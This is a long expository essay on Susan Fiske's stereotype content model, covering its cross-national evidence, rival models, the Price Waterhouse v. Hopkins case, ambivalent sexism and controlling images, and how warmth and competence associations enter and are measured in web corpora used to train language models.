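Later average correlations in Fiske's slides, across 36 samples from 25 nations, were .90 for status and competence but only −.32 for competition and warmth. Fiske and others then revised the measures. They had asked only about competition for resources, so they added conflict over values, and they also added "trustworthy" and "moral" to the warmth traits. The link between competition and warmth became much stronger, with a regression coefficient of −1.11 instead of −0.30. But the revised prediction is less distinctive, because it is not very surprising that people distrust groups whose values clash with theirs, and this distrust has little to do with competition.

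Mixed stereotypes were more common in unequal countries. Across 37 national samples, groups rated as more competent also tended to be rated as warmer (an average correlation of .40). This tendency was weaker where incomes were more unequal, with South Africa near one end and French-speaking Switzerland near the other. Unequal societies may have more need of stereotypes that explain why some groups deserve sympathy but not advancement. But inequality accounted for only about 12% of the variation between countries.

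*Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* is one of the largest tests in a single country, with 1,315 students in its main sample. Across 41 groups, status correlated with competence at .81, and competition correlated with warmth at −.77. The study classifies 35 of the groups as having mixed stereotypes, yet warmth and competence correlated positively, at .585. Many of those groups may therefore have scored only slightly higher on one dimension than on the other, a difference that a large sample can easily detect.

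*Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* (2019) finds that status was the best predictor of ethnic stereotypes, but notes that the link between status and competence is weaker in Russia and other post-communist states. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* (2021) mentions these societies' socialist organization as an explanation. People who saw officials rise through party connections may be less likely to see a good job as proof of talent.

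Brasil, Cúnico and Costa (2025), in *The Covered Face of Stereotypes*, asked 245 people in southern Brazil to rate male and female versions of each group, such as male and female doctors. The differences more often favored the men. Participants rated women as both warmer and more competent than their male counterparts only if the women were unemployed, poor or Black. These results fit poorly with the model, which suggests that women would be rated less competent but warmer than men. But the study is weak evidence against the model, because about 94% of participants were White and the researchers counted "trustworthy" as a competence trait and "confident" as a warmth trait, the reverse of the original scales.

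### Disputes over the dimensions

Some psychologists think that "warmth" combines morality and sociability, which don't always go together. A con artist, for example, can be charming but dishonest. Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto therefore separate the two in the behavioral regulation model, and argue that morality matters most when people judge others or take pride in their own group. Fiske's original scale counted both "sincere" and "good-natured" as warmth, so it could not distinguish a group that people trust from one they only find pleasant.

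In 2016, Alex Koch and colleagues posed a more radical challenge with the ABC model, which stands for agency, beliefs and communion. They asked participants how similar various groups were to one another, rather than giving them a list of traits, and then worked out which dimensions best accounted for the answers. The first was agency, which includes status and power. The second ran from conservative to progressive beliefs, and the third was communion, which is close to warmth.

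In the ABC model, people infer a group's communion, or warmth, from how similar the group is to them in agency and beliefs. For example, a company founder might find entrepreneurs trustworthy, while an employee on strike might not. Koch and colleagues found that people in the United States, Germany, India and South Africa agreed less about groups' communion than about their agency and beliefs. If so, society may have no single view of how warm a group is, and what a body of text implies about a group's warmth would depend on who wrote it.

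Fiske's slides offer evidence on the other side. When she and her colleagues asked people for whatever characteristics came to mind about a group, about 31% of the answers concerned competence and 28% concerned warmth. Beliefs, including politics and religion, came up much less often. People therefore use Fiske's two dimensions without prompting, although much of what they write falls outside both.

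In 2021 Fiske, Koch, Ellemers and proponents of two other models, including Abele, tried to settle their differences. Their paper, *Navigating the Social World*, proposes a "vertical" dimension for getting ahead, made up of ability and assertiveness, and a "horizontal" one for getting along, made up of friendliness and morality. Researchers can measure the two dimensions or all four parts, depending on their question. This seems a sensible answer to the dispute about morality.

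The proposal did not settle the dispute with the ABC model. Four of the five camps accepted it, but the ABC camp still wanted beliefs as a third dimension and status as part of the vertical dimension. Making status part of that dimension would undermine Fiske's theory, because if status is part of what competence means, the finding that status predicts competence is true by definition and explains nothing. The camps suggest that some of the disagreement may come from the number of groups people are asked about. In studies of the ABC model, participants are typically asked about 40 or more groups at once, which may encourage them to sort the groups as detached observers, whereas someone thinking about a few groups can imagine meeting their members.

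The camps also disagree about which dimension comes first. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that warmth does, because a stranger's intentions matter most for survival. They cite evidence that people can judge whether a face looks trustworthy after seeing it for a tenth of a second. But Abele and colleagues observe that Fiske's 1993 theory of power implies the opposite. If people pay attention to those who control resources, they should notice who has high status before they ask what those people intend. On that view, people might see a subordinate group as warm mainly because they have felt no need to examine its intentions.

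### Whether the ratings are comparable

All these comparisons assume that the rating scales work the same way for every group. "Confident" might suggest ability in a disabled person and arrogance in a rich one. If so, the two groups' competence scores would measure slightly different things, and comparing them would not reliably show which group is seen as more competent.

Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, tested this assumption on published data from more than 31,000 English-speaking and German participants. The items on each scale generally gave consistent results. But the items divided properly into one warmth factor and one competence factor in only about 35% of 1,093 cases, and the scales worked similarly enough across groups to justify comparing the groups' averages in only about 11%. Friehs and colleagues also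 cite an earlier review that called the development of the original scales "highly problematic", partly because of small, homogeneous samples and an unclear choice of items.

Their test was demanding because a case had to meet every criterion for fit, and failing it does not show that the model's conclusions are false. Only a large flaw in the scales could create the gap of more than a full point between ratings of elderly people's warmth and competence, especially as that gap recurred with different items and samples. In Study 2, participants rated Muslims 0.2 points higher for competence than for warmth. That difference was statistically significant, but it is small enough that it could easily be a product of the scales.

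## How stereotypes hold subordinate groups in place

In her 1993 article, Fiske discussed why powerful people stereotype their subordinates and claimed that these stereotypes help to keep subordinates where they are, so power and stereotyping reinforce each other. Suppose a manager thinks his older employees are slow with computers and gives a new software project to someone younger. The older employees then have less to show at their next review, and he has no more reason to notice them than before.

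Fiske argued that stereotypes are controlling "by their very nature", not only through discrimination. People who know what others expect of their group may have to plan around those expectations. A 60-year-old applicant might spend half an interview proving that she can use a spreadsheet, while a younger applicant can use that time to discuss the job.

### Descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes

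A descriptive stereotype is a belief about how members of a group behave, such as "women are less aggressive than men." A prescriptive stereotype is a belief about how they ought to behave, such as "women should be more caring than men." Both examples come from *A Multiple Identity Approach to Gender*, a study of how people perceive stereotypes of women. Its participants found the prescriptive statements significantly more problematic than the descriptive ones.

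The difference between descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes matters most when someone does not fit them. An aggressive woman is only an exception to the descriptive belief that women are gentle, and people who get to know her may revise their view of her. But someone who thinks women should be gentle will see her aggression as wrong.

### *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*

Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse when the partners in her Washington office proposed her for partnership in 1982. Only 7 of the firm's 662 partners were women, and she was the only woman among that year's 88 candidates. She had played a key role in winning a State Department contract worth about $25 million. The trial judge found that no other candidate had a comparable record of securing major contracts, according to the Supreme Court's opinions, which Open Casebook reprints in *Mixed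 Motive and Systemic Disparate Treatment*. The firm admitted 47 candidates, rejected 21 and put the other 20, including Hopkins, on hold. Her office later declined to propose her again, and she sued.

Nearly all the complaints about Hopkins concerned her "interpersonal skills". One partner called her "macho", another thought she "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third recommended "a course at charm school". Thomas Beyer, the partner who had to explain the decision to her, advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely", and to wear make-up and jewelry.

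This put Hopkins in a bind. Her job involved bringing in business, giving orders and pushing people to meet deadlines. If she did these things forcefully, some partners would object that she was unfeminine, but a gentler manner might make them doubt that she could do the job. In *Listening to Dr. Fiske*, an article on the case, the law professor Chamallas (1990) points out that the firm had promoted one man whom colleagues compared to a "Marine drill sergeant" and another whom they called "abrasive and overbearing". The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, accepted the firm's explanation that both men had special skills it needed. Chamallas asks why winning a multimillion-dollar contract did not count as a special skill. The question is fair, but two men are too few to establish a double standard.

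Fiske testified that stereotyping had played a major part in the decision. She had not met Hopkins or anyone else at the firm, and relied mainly on the partners' written comments and on facts about the firm. She also drew on Rosabeth Moss Kanter's research on "tokens", people whose group makes up about 15% or less of an organization. Colleagues notice tokens more than they notice others and are more likely to think of them as members of a category. Fiske added that the firm had vague criteria for judging personality and gave a lot of weight to partners who barely knew Hopkins. Partners also seemed to describe the same behavior in opposite ways, with supporters calling Hopkins outspoken and independent and opponents calling her overbearing and arrogant.

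This evidence shows more clearly that the firm's procedures invited stereotyping than that stereotyping changed the result. Fiske admitted that she could not be certain about any particular comment. Gesell found that the firm had not made up its concerns about how Hopkins treated staff, and Chamallas mentions trial evidence that Hopkins once yelled obscenities at a consultant for 45 minutes.

The Supreme Court decided the case in May 1989. Six of the nine justices agreed that if an employee shows that her sex contributed to a decision, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway, although they disagreed about how large the contribution had to be. They required the employer to show only that this was more likely than not. The lower courts had demanded stronger proof from Price Waterhouse, so the justices reversed the judgment against the firm and sent the case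 back to Gesell, who ruled for Hopkins again in May 1990.

Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the six, argued that employers take sex into account whenever they act on the idea that a female employee "cannot be aggressive, or that she must not be". The idea that she cannot be aggressive is a descriptive stereotype, and the idea that she must not be is a prescriptive one. The prescriptive stereotype fits Hopkins's case better, since nobody at the firm doubted that she could be aggressive.

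*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* was the first Supreme Court case to use psychological research on sex stereotyping, according to *Social science research on trial*, by Fiske, Bersoff and colleagues. The justices did not rely heavily on that research. Brennan was tempted to call Fiske's testimony "icing on Hopkins' cake", reasoning that nobody needs a psychologist to find a stereotype in the remark about charm school. Chamallas replies that the testimony mattered most for comments that did not mention sex, such as a claim by someone who hardly knew Hopkins that staff "universally disliked" her. Few employers now put remarks about charm school in writing, so comments that do not mention sex are probably the harder and more common problem.

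### Hostile and benevolent sexism

Hopkins lost favor for breaking a prescriptive stereotype. Women who conform to one often receive praise and affection, but Peter Glick and Fiske argued that this approval can also keep them subordinate. In their 1996 theory of ambivalent sexism, hostile sexism is resentment of women who seem to want power over men, and benevolent sexism is a protective, admiring attitude towards women who keep to traditional roles.

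In *Hostile and benevolent sexism*, Glick and Fiske divide each attitude into three parts, which concern power, differences between the sexes, and sexuality. A benevolent sexist thinks that men should protect women, that women are purer than men, and that a man needs a woman's love. A hostile sexist thinks that men should control women, that women are less able, and that women use sex to manipulate men. Their questionnaire includes the statement "Women should be cherished and protected by men". Many people would agree with it without thinking of themselves as sexist.

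The theory attributes this mixture to the unusual relationship between men and women. Men have traditionally had more power, but they also depend on women as mothers, wives and lovers, so they would lose a good deal by being openly hostile to all women. Cuddy and colleagues describe benevolent sexism as an incentive for women to stay in traditional roles and hostile sexism as a deterrent to leaving them. For example, a man may be devoted to his wife while she stays at home, but turn cold when she applies for a job like his.

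In *An ambivalent alliance*, Glick and Fiske report that hostile and benevolent sexism were positively correlated in a study of more than 15,000 people in 19 nations. Women also held fewer powerful positions in government and business in countries where people endorsed benevolent sexism more strongly. A later study of 62 countries, part of a project described in Anglia Ruskin University's *Towards Gender Harmony*, found that countries with more benevolent sexism had fewer women in paid work and a wider gap between the sexes in housework. Most participants in that study were students, and it measured benevolent sexism with only three questions.

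In the same study, women endorsed benevolent sexism more strongly in countries where men were more hostile, and in some very sexist countries they endorsed it more strongly than men did. The researchers compare this to a protection racket, in which the threat comes from the same group that offers the protection. Comparisons between countries cannot show that men's hostility causes women's attitudes. However, in an earlier experiment by Fischer, women endorsed benevolent sexism more after seeing fake poll results in which men appeared very hostile.

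Bareket and Fiske (2023), in *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature*, examined 654 articles and concluded that hostile sexism mainly protects men's power while benevolent sexism mainly enforces traditional roles. The review is useful for its breadth, but it assesses a theory that Fiske helped create.

Older people may also receive affection in return for deference. In an experiment that Cuddy and colleagues review, 55 students read about an elderly man who was described as more or less competent. The students rated him as warmer when he was less competent. Evidence of his competence did not raise their ratings of it, so he had little to gain from proving himself. This was one small study of one fictional man, but the result is consistent with the idea that people use warmth to reward those who fit a stereotype.

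### How stereotypes affect treatment

If stereotypes help to hold groups in place, they should affect how people treat those groups. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) extended the stereotype content model to predict this treatment in *The BIAS Map* (short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"). They distinguish helping from harming, and active behavior, which takes deliberate effort, from passive behavior, which takes less. Attacking someone is active harm, and leaving them out is passive harm. Passive help includes cooperating with people for convenience, such as choosing a classmate for a project because her group has a reputation for being clever.

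Perceived warmth should determine active behavior, because people feel some urgency about whether others mean well. Perceived competence should determine passive behavior, because people want to associate with those who have something to offer and can ignore those who do not. The map therefore adds a predicted treatment to each combination and its emotion:

| How people see the group | Emotion | Predicted treatment |
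|---|---|---|
| Warm, not competent | Pity | Active help, passive harm |
| Competent, not warm | Envy | Passive help, active harm |
| Neither | Contempt | Active and passive harm |
| Both | Admiration | Active and passive help |

Pity matters most for the argument that stereotypes control subordinate groups. A town might, out of pity, run a lunch club for its disabled residents but never ask any of them to join the committee that plans it, so they receive help without gaining any say over what happens to them.

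The 2007 paper reports two surveys with 616 people in total and two experiments with 350. The main survey was a telephone poll of 571 American adults, weighted to match the census. Each person rated 4 of 20 groups on warmth, competence, the emotions they arouse, and how Americans treat them. The questions about treatment used verbs such as "help", "attack", "associate with" and "exclude".

Across the 20 groups, warmth correlated with active help at .73 and with active harm at −.55. Competence correlated with passive help at .77 and with passive harm at −.68. As predicted, competence was almost uncorrelated with active help (.08). The pattern was less clear when the researchers analyzed individual participants' ratings. Warmth then correlated slightly more with passive help (.53) than with active help (.47), which the map does not predict.

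Emotions generally predicted treatment better than stereotypes did. Contempt correlated with active harm at .93, and pity correlated with both active help (.51) and passive harm (.65). Envy was the exception, since its correlation with active harm across groups was only .22 and not significant. In a follow-up survey, anger accounted for the link between envy and active harm. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an envied group in normal times and attack it in a crisis, as happened to Jews in Nazi Germany and the Tutsi in Rwanda.

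In one of the experiments, students read about an invented immigrant group that the researchers described as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. Their predictions of how people would treat the group followed the same pattern. This supports a causal link between stereotypes and expected treatment, because the group had no real history that could explain the predictions.

None of these studies observed anyone being helped or harmed. In the telephone survey, people reported how they thought Americans treat each group, and they may have inferred this from the stereotype. Someone who knows that older people are supposed to be sweet and helpless could guess that others protect them. One result also fits poorly with the idea that people pity traditional women. Respondents to the telephone survey rated housewives as both warm and competent, unlike respondents in the earlier samples, and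 the researchers could not explain why.

### Patricia Hill Collins's controlling images

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins had already argued that stereotypes are a form of control. Collins (1999), in *Black Feminist Thought*, whose first edition appeared in 1990, uses the term "controlling images" for stock portrayals of Black women that make racism, sexism and poverty look natural. The phrase is Collins's, not Fiske's, although Fiske also wrote that stereotypes exert control. Four of the images are:

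- **The mammy** is a faithful, obedient servant who cares for a White family as if it were her own. Collins argues that slaveowners and later employers used this image to justify keeping Black women in domestic service.
- **The matriarch** is the mother in a Black household, too strong and too often at work. The image blames her for her children's failures and for driving men away, which draws attention away from low wages and poor schools.
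- **The welfare mother** is lazy and has children she expects the state to support. Collins connects her with slaveowners' view of Black women as "breeders", and with later attempts to control poor women's fertility.
- **The jezebel** is sexually aggressive. Slaveowners used this image to excuse the rape of enslaved women.

Collins also describes the "Black lady", a professional woman who supposedly owes her position to affirmative action. Public Seminar's *Recognizing One's Oppression* (2016) observes that her list does not include the "angry Black woman", perhaps the most familiar image today.

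Black women face contradictory demands under these images. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the mammy has to be meek, while the matriarch is criticized for being strong. A Black woman who spent long hours looking after a White employer's children could therefore be judged a good mammy at work and, because of the same job, a bad mother at home. This resembles Hopkins's bind, but the woman could not escape it by changing her manner.

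Collins begins with the history of Black women and asks what institutions such as slavery, domestic service and the welfare system gained from each image. Fiske focuses first on the person doing the stereotyping and tests predictions with ratings and experiments. This method can show how widely Americans share a stereotype and what happens when status changes, but it is less able to explain why these images became attached to Black women in particular.

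Some of the images fit the stereotype content model fairly well. The mammy is warm and subordinate, and the welfare mother resembles the welfare recipients whom Fiske's participants rated low on both warmth and competence. The jezebel has no obvious place in the model, because neither dimension covers sexuality. A survey that asked separately about "women" and "Black people" could miss all four images. Chamallas similarly criticizes discrimination law, in which courts have tended to treat White, middle-class, straight women as the standard case.

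Collins's account is harder to prove wrong. If a meek woman is a mammy and a forceful one a matriarch, almost any portrayal of a Black woman can count as a controlling image. Collins could reply that this is the trap she is describing, but researchers who look for these images in films or in stories written by language models still need to decide in advance what would not count as one.

### Do stereotypes reflect real social roles?

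Alice Eagly's social role theory offers a rival explanation that doesn't assume a motive to control anyone. It holds that people learn stereotypes by watching what members of a group typically do. For example, they see more women than men looking after small children and conclude that women are caring. If the theory is right, this stereotype partly reflects a real difference in how women and men spend their time.

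The usual reply is that a role is poor evidence of someone's nature. A receptionist has to be pleasant to keep her job, whatever she is like at home. Stereotypes also partly determine who gets which role. In an earlier year, a Price Waterhouse partner repeatedly said that he could not take any woman seriously as a candidate for partner, and the firm still counted his vote. A junior employee who noticed that almost all the partners were men might have concluded that men were better suited to the work.

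These replies show that a stereotype can match people's roles and still be unfair, but they do not show that Eagly is wrong about where its content comes from. Both accounts could be right, since people may come to believe that women are caring by observing them, and something else may turn that belief into a demand that women be caring. Social role theory explains the demand less well than the belief, because seeing that most women behave gently gives no reason to punish one who doesn't.

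### Can researchers test whether stereotypes justify inequality?

Fiske's claim that stereotypes justify the status quo has much in common with system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. They argued that people want to see existing social arrangements as fair, even when those arrangements disadvantage their own group.

A 2005 experiment by Jost and Aaron Kay provides some of the most direct evidence. Women who read statements expressing benevolent sexism then judged society to be fairer than did women who read only hostile statements or women in a control group. As Glick and Fiske would expect, flattery made inequality seem more acceptable than hostility did. The experiment measured opinions shortly after reading, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether it deters women from actions such as asking for a raise.

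Even if a flattering stereotype makes inequality seem fair, that may not be why people hold it. To show that it is, researchers would need evidence that people adopt the stereotype, or hold it more firmly, when a hierarchy needs defending. The weak tendency for mixed stereotypes to be more common in unequal countries is evidence of this kind. Experiments that threatened a hierarchy and then measured stereotypes of the group at the bottom would be a better test. For now, there is reasonable evidence that flattering stereotypes can make inequality more acceptable, but much less evidence that people hold them for this reason.

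## How trait associations enter the text that models learn from

A language model can learn a stereotype only from what people write, whatever causes them to hold it. A manager who thinks older employees are kind but slow may never write that, but he might thank a retiring analyst on the company's website for being "a lovely colleague" and welcome her young replacement as "razor-sharp". A training corpus contains many such word choices, along with pages that state stereotypes outright.

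### How wording conveys a stereotype

Some phrasings of a stereotype are stronger than others. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) draws on sociolinguistics to compare "Women can't drive in the rain" with "She is female and can't drive in the rain". The first sentence attributes a lasting trait to a whole group, while the second describes one driver.

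Writers also tend to describe behavior they expected in general terms ("Grandpa is hopeless with computers") but explain behavior that surprised them ("Grandpa fixed the router, because he used to be an engineer"). The explanation presents Grandpa as an exception, so even a sentence about a capable old man can leave the stereotype intact.

### Who writes web text, and about whom

People who write web pages rarely state their background, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations, and most of those whose location the researchers could identify were American or British. The individuals mostly had creative or media jobs. In a corpus like this, more of the text about care-home residents may well come from the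 companies that house them than from the residents themselves.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus of 365 million pages from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where authors are, because many sites use foreign data centers, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

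Men also appear in web text far more often than women. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of named people in samples from August 2024. About 67% of the mentions were of Western men, 17% of Western women, 12% of men from former colonies or from minorities such as African Americans, and 4% of women from those groups. The method could identify only people with Wikipedia pages, which cover more men and Westerners, so it probably overstates the gap. But *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also reports more words for men than for women in both the corpus behind BERT, an early language model from Google, and a small corpus meant to suit children.

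### What writers leave unsaid

Writers usually mention someone's identity only when they think readers would otherwise assume something else. An American journalist might write "a Black senator" or "a gay senator" but would seldom write "a White senator" or "a straight senator", because writers treat White and straight people as the default, or unmarked, groups. Much of what a corpus contains about these groups is therefore attached to words such as "senator" and "neighbor", while words for subordinate groups appear more often on pages about the group itself, such as reports about discrimination.

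People mention unusual things more than usual ones, a tendency known as reporting bias. A local news site will cover a 90-year-old who runs a marathon and ignore the thousands of others that age who went for a walk. That story links old age with stamina, so reporting bias can weaken a stereotype as well as strengthen it. How often a trait appears with a group in text is therefore poor evidence of how common the trait is in that group.

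### What filters remove

Developers filter web pages before training models on them. Some filters delete pages that contain words on a list, some use a classifier to find toxic language, and some keep pages that resemble a source the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia.

C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally drawn up for a search engine's autocomplete. The list included "sex". Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of a sample of deleted pages were largely sexual, and that others concerned medicine, science or law. Pages mentioning sexual orientations were especially likely to be deleted. The filter also removed 42% of pages that a classifier had labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English.

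The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. It depends on a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language (their name for the variety) to check its choices. The speakers found features of the variety in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had identified with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Still, filtering with C4's word list made every grammatical feature of African American Language that Deas and colleagues measured less frequent, and 13 of the 16 newer filters they tested were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in White Mainstream English.

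Filters differ in whether they remove more mentions of women or of men. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A filter that favored pages resembling those popular on Reddit removed more mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). That filter also kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, so it could not replace a toxicity filter.

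Removing mentions of a group does not necessarily make its portrayal worse. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Deleting pages that mention them probably weakens the link between women and sex in the corpus, but deleting every page with the word "sex" also removes articles on women's health.

Quality filters can also favor people with higher status, though they do not always favor the more powerful. Lucy and colleagues simulated a filter that discarded the 10% of pages least like Wikipedia, and it removed about 20% of the pages from sites whose owners called themselves "momma" or "dental assistant". When they instead kept only the 10% of pages most like Wikipedia, 35% of those from people who called themselves a "laureate" remained. Across several filters, pages connected with less prestigious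 occupations scored slightly worse. But the researchers found no link between a page's score and the wealth of its country, and nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations.

### Counting words that occur together

The simplest way to look for a trait association in a corpus is to count how often a group and a trait appear in the same sentence. The raw count is misleading because common words appear together often by chance. Researchers therefore use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the actual count with the count expected if the two words were unrelated:

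PMI(g, t) = log₂ [ P(g, t) / (P(g) × P(t)) ]

P(g) is the share of sentences containing the group word, P(t) is the share containing the trait word, and P(g, t) is the share containing both.

Suppose a corpus has a million sentences. "Grandmother" appears in 2,000 of them, "sweet" in 5,000 and "ambitious" in 4,000. If the words were unrelated, "grandmother" would appear with "sweet" in about 10 sentences and with "ambitious" in about 8. If it appears with "sweet" in 80, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(80/10), or 3. If it appears with "ambitious" in only 2, the PMI is log₂(2/8), or −2. PMI is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they occur together less often.

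PMI exaggerates links with rare words. If "indomitable" appears in only two sentences and one of them happens to mention a grandmother, its PMI is about 8, far above the score for "sweet". A normalized version, which Lucy and colleagues used to find words typical of each occupation, divides PMI by −log₂ P(g, t). In this example, the normalized scores are closer, at 0.40 for "indomitable" and 0.22 for "sweet", but still rank the words in the wrong order. Researchers therefore often ignore words below a minimum frequency.

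Leaving default identities unstated causes a different error. Suppose "nurse" appears in 1,000 sentences of the same corpus, and "male" and "female" in 2,000 each, so that each would appear with "nurse" in 2 sentences by chance. Because writers assume that nurses are women, "male" might appear with "nurse" in 64 sentences and "female" in only 8. "Male" would then have a PMI of 5 and "female" a PMI of 2, although both writers and readers think of nursing as women's work. Counting pronouns as well would help, since many of the other sentences would refer to the nurse as "she".

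PMI also ignores what a sentence claims. "Nurses are never rude" counts as a link between nurses and rudeness.

### Comparing word embeddings

Two words can be related without ever sharing a sentence. "Grandmother" might rarely appear beside "doting" but often appear in the same sort of passage. Word embeddings capture this because they give similar lists of numbers to words from similar contexts. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

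cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings often have 300 numbers, but this example uses two. If "grandmother" is (3, 1) and "sweet" is (2, 1), their similarity is 7/(√10 × √5), or about 0.99. If "ambitious" is (1, 3), its similarity to "grandmother" is 6/(√10 × √10), or 0.60.

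*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a similarity score that runs from −1 for opposite meanings to 0 for no relation and 1 for identical meanings. In practice, opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest" often score high because people use them in the same contexts. A high score between a group and "dishonest" could therefore come from writers who call its members dishonest, writers who defend their honesty, or both.

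Words with several meanings also cause problems. An ordinary embedding has one list of numbers for "rich", which mixes rich people with rich soil and rich desserts. Meanings also change over time. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* notes that "gay" meant "cheerful" in the early 20th century, so a careless researcher studying old books might conclude that attitudes to gay people were once unusually positive.

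### Dictionaries of warmth and competence

To compare a corpus with Fiske's model, researchers convert trait words into ratings of warmth and competence, usually with a dictionary in which people have rated each word. The largest, Words of Warmth, covers more than 42,000 words and phrases and has separate ratings for trust and sociability. A researcher can then average the ratings of all the words that appear near "immigrant", for example.

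The main danger is mistaking pleasantness for warmth. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) describes an older dictionary that rates words for pleasantness and dominance. Some researchers treat dominance as competence, and pleasantness can stand in for warmth because researchers have argued that it is the largest component of warmth. But "brilliant" is pleasant without being warm. If pleasantness counts as warmth, a group that writers admire for its ability will also appear warm, and the "competent but cold" stereotype could disappear from the results.

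People will also rate words that have little to do with character. In *Relations of social cognition with affective states*, Żuk, Chęciński and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for 2,650 Polish words. "Sponge" scored 54 out of 100 for warmth and 50 for competence, and the researchers attribute such middling scores to ambiguity. In a large corpus, thousands of these words could push every group's average towards the middle.

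A dictionary cannot detect a judgment that no single word expresses. Ayesh and colleagues had people rate 1,633 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a person or group. One social media post asked everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting could continue for the grown-ups. Raters judged that it portrayed religious people as highly incompetent, although it contains no obvious word for incompetence. Raters agreed less about competence (a reliability score of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about trust (0.60). The lower agreement about competence matters for Fiske's theory because the theory's strongest prediction is that status determines perceived competence.

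### Traits at the intersection of race, gender and class

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) made one of the broadest measurements of traits in web text in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*. They tested 100 traits using embeddings trained on 840 billion words from Common Crawl. For each trait, they subtracted its similarity to words for Black people from its similarity to words for White people, then did the same for women and men. If "clever" scored 0.30 with the White words, 0.22 with the Black words, 0.28 with the men's words and 0.25 with the women's, they would assign it to White men.

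They called this procedure Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction. It assigned 59% of the traits to White men and 5% to Black women, but other embeddings gave quite different results:

| Embeddings | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
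| BERT, one of three methods | 26% | 61% | 7% | 6% |

The share for White people is large in every row, but Black women's share is no longer very low in the two sets trained on Wikipedia. BERT, which adjusts each word's numbers to the rest of the sentence, put White women ahead of White men with all three methods. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that less expected combinations of high and low power, such as "rich woman", may stand out in BERT.

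The procedure assigns every trait to exactly one combination, however small the difference in similarity, so the result does not show that 59% of traits in English describe White men. If the White words are slightly closer than the Black words to personality traits in general, nearly every trait will count as White. This could easily happen, because the list of White words included nationalities such as "American".

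The procedure also combines separate measurements of race and gender, so it can assign a trait to Black women even if no sentence in the corpus mentions a Black woman. It therefore could not detect the mammy or the other images Collins describes, which apply specifically to Black women.

Charlesworth and colleagues tested the procedure on 143 occupations by comparing its results with US labor statistics. It identified the correct combination of race and gender for 57% of them, which their test could not distinguish from chance. Among occupations with a clear majority of one race and gender, it was correct 69% of the time. These results give some support to the overall pattern but little to claims about individual traits.

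Class had less effect than race on how many traits a group received. Black rich people received 5% and Black poor people 6%, perhaps because writers rarely mention that someone is rich unless the wealth is extreme. But class had a large effect on which traits a group received. Before comparing them, the researchers rescaled the scores so that each combination had a similar number of traits:

| Combination | Positive traits | Warm traits | Competent traits |
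|---|---|---|---|
| White and rich | 78% | 81% | 78% |
| Black and rich | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| White and poor | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Black and poor | 21% | 21% | 25% |

The poor are associated with neither warmth nor competence, as in Fiske's surveys. The rich are associated with both, whereas Fiske's participants rated them as competent but not especially warm. Charlesworth and colleagues interpret this as a halo effect, in which a powerful group gets credit for every good quality. But the warm and competent percentages are nearly the same as the positive ones, so all three columns may mostly measure pleasantness. That seems to me a more likely explanation for much of the result.

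### Differences between kinds of text

Stereotypes also vary between sources within a corpus. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A developer's choice of sources can therefore change which associations a corpus contains. These figures measure only how positive the words are, so they cannot be used to tell whether writers portrayed either group as warm or competent.

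Text that seems to come from a subordinate group may be an outsider's imitation. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognized African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the texts that the classifier had selected from C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

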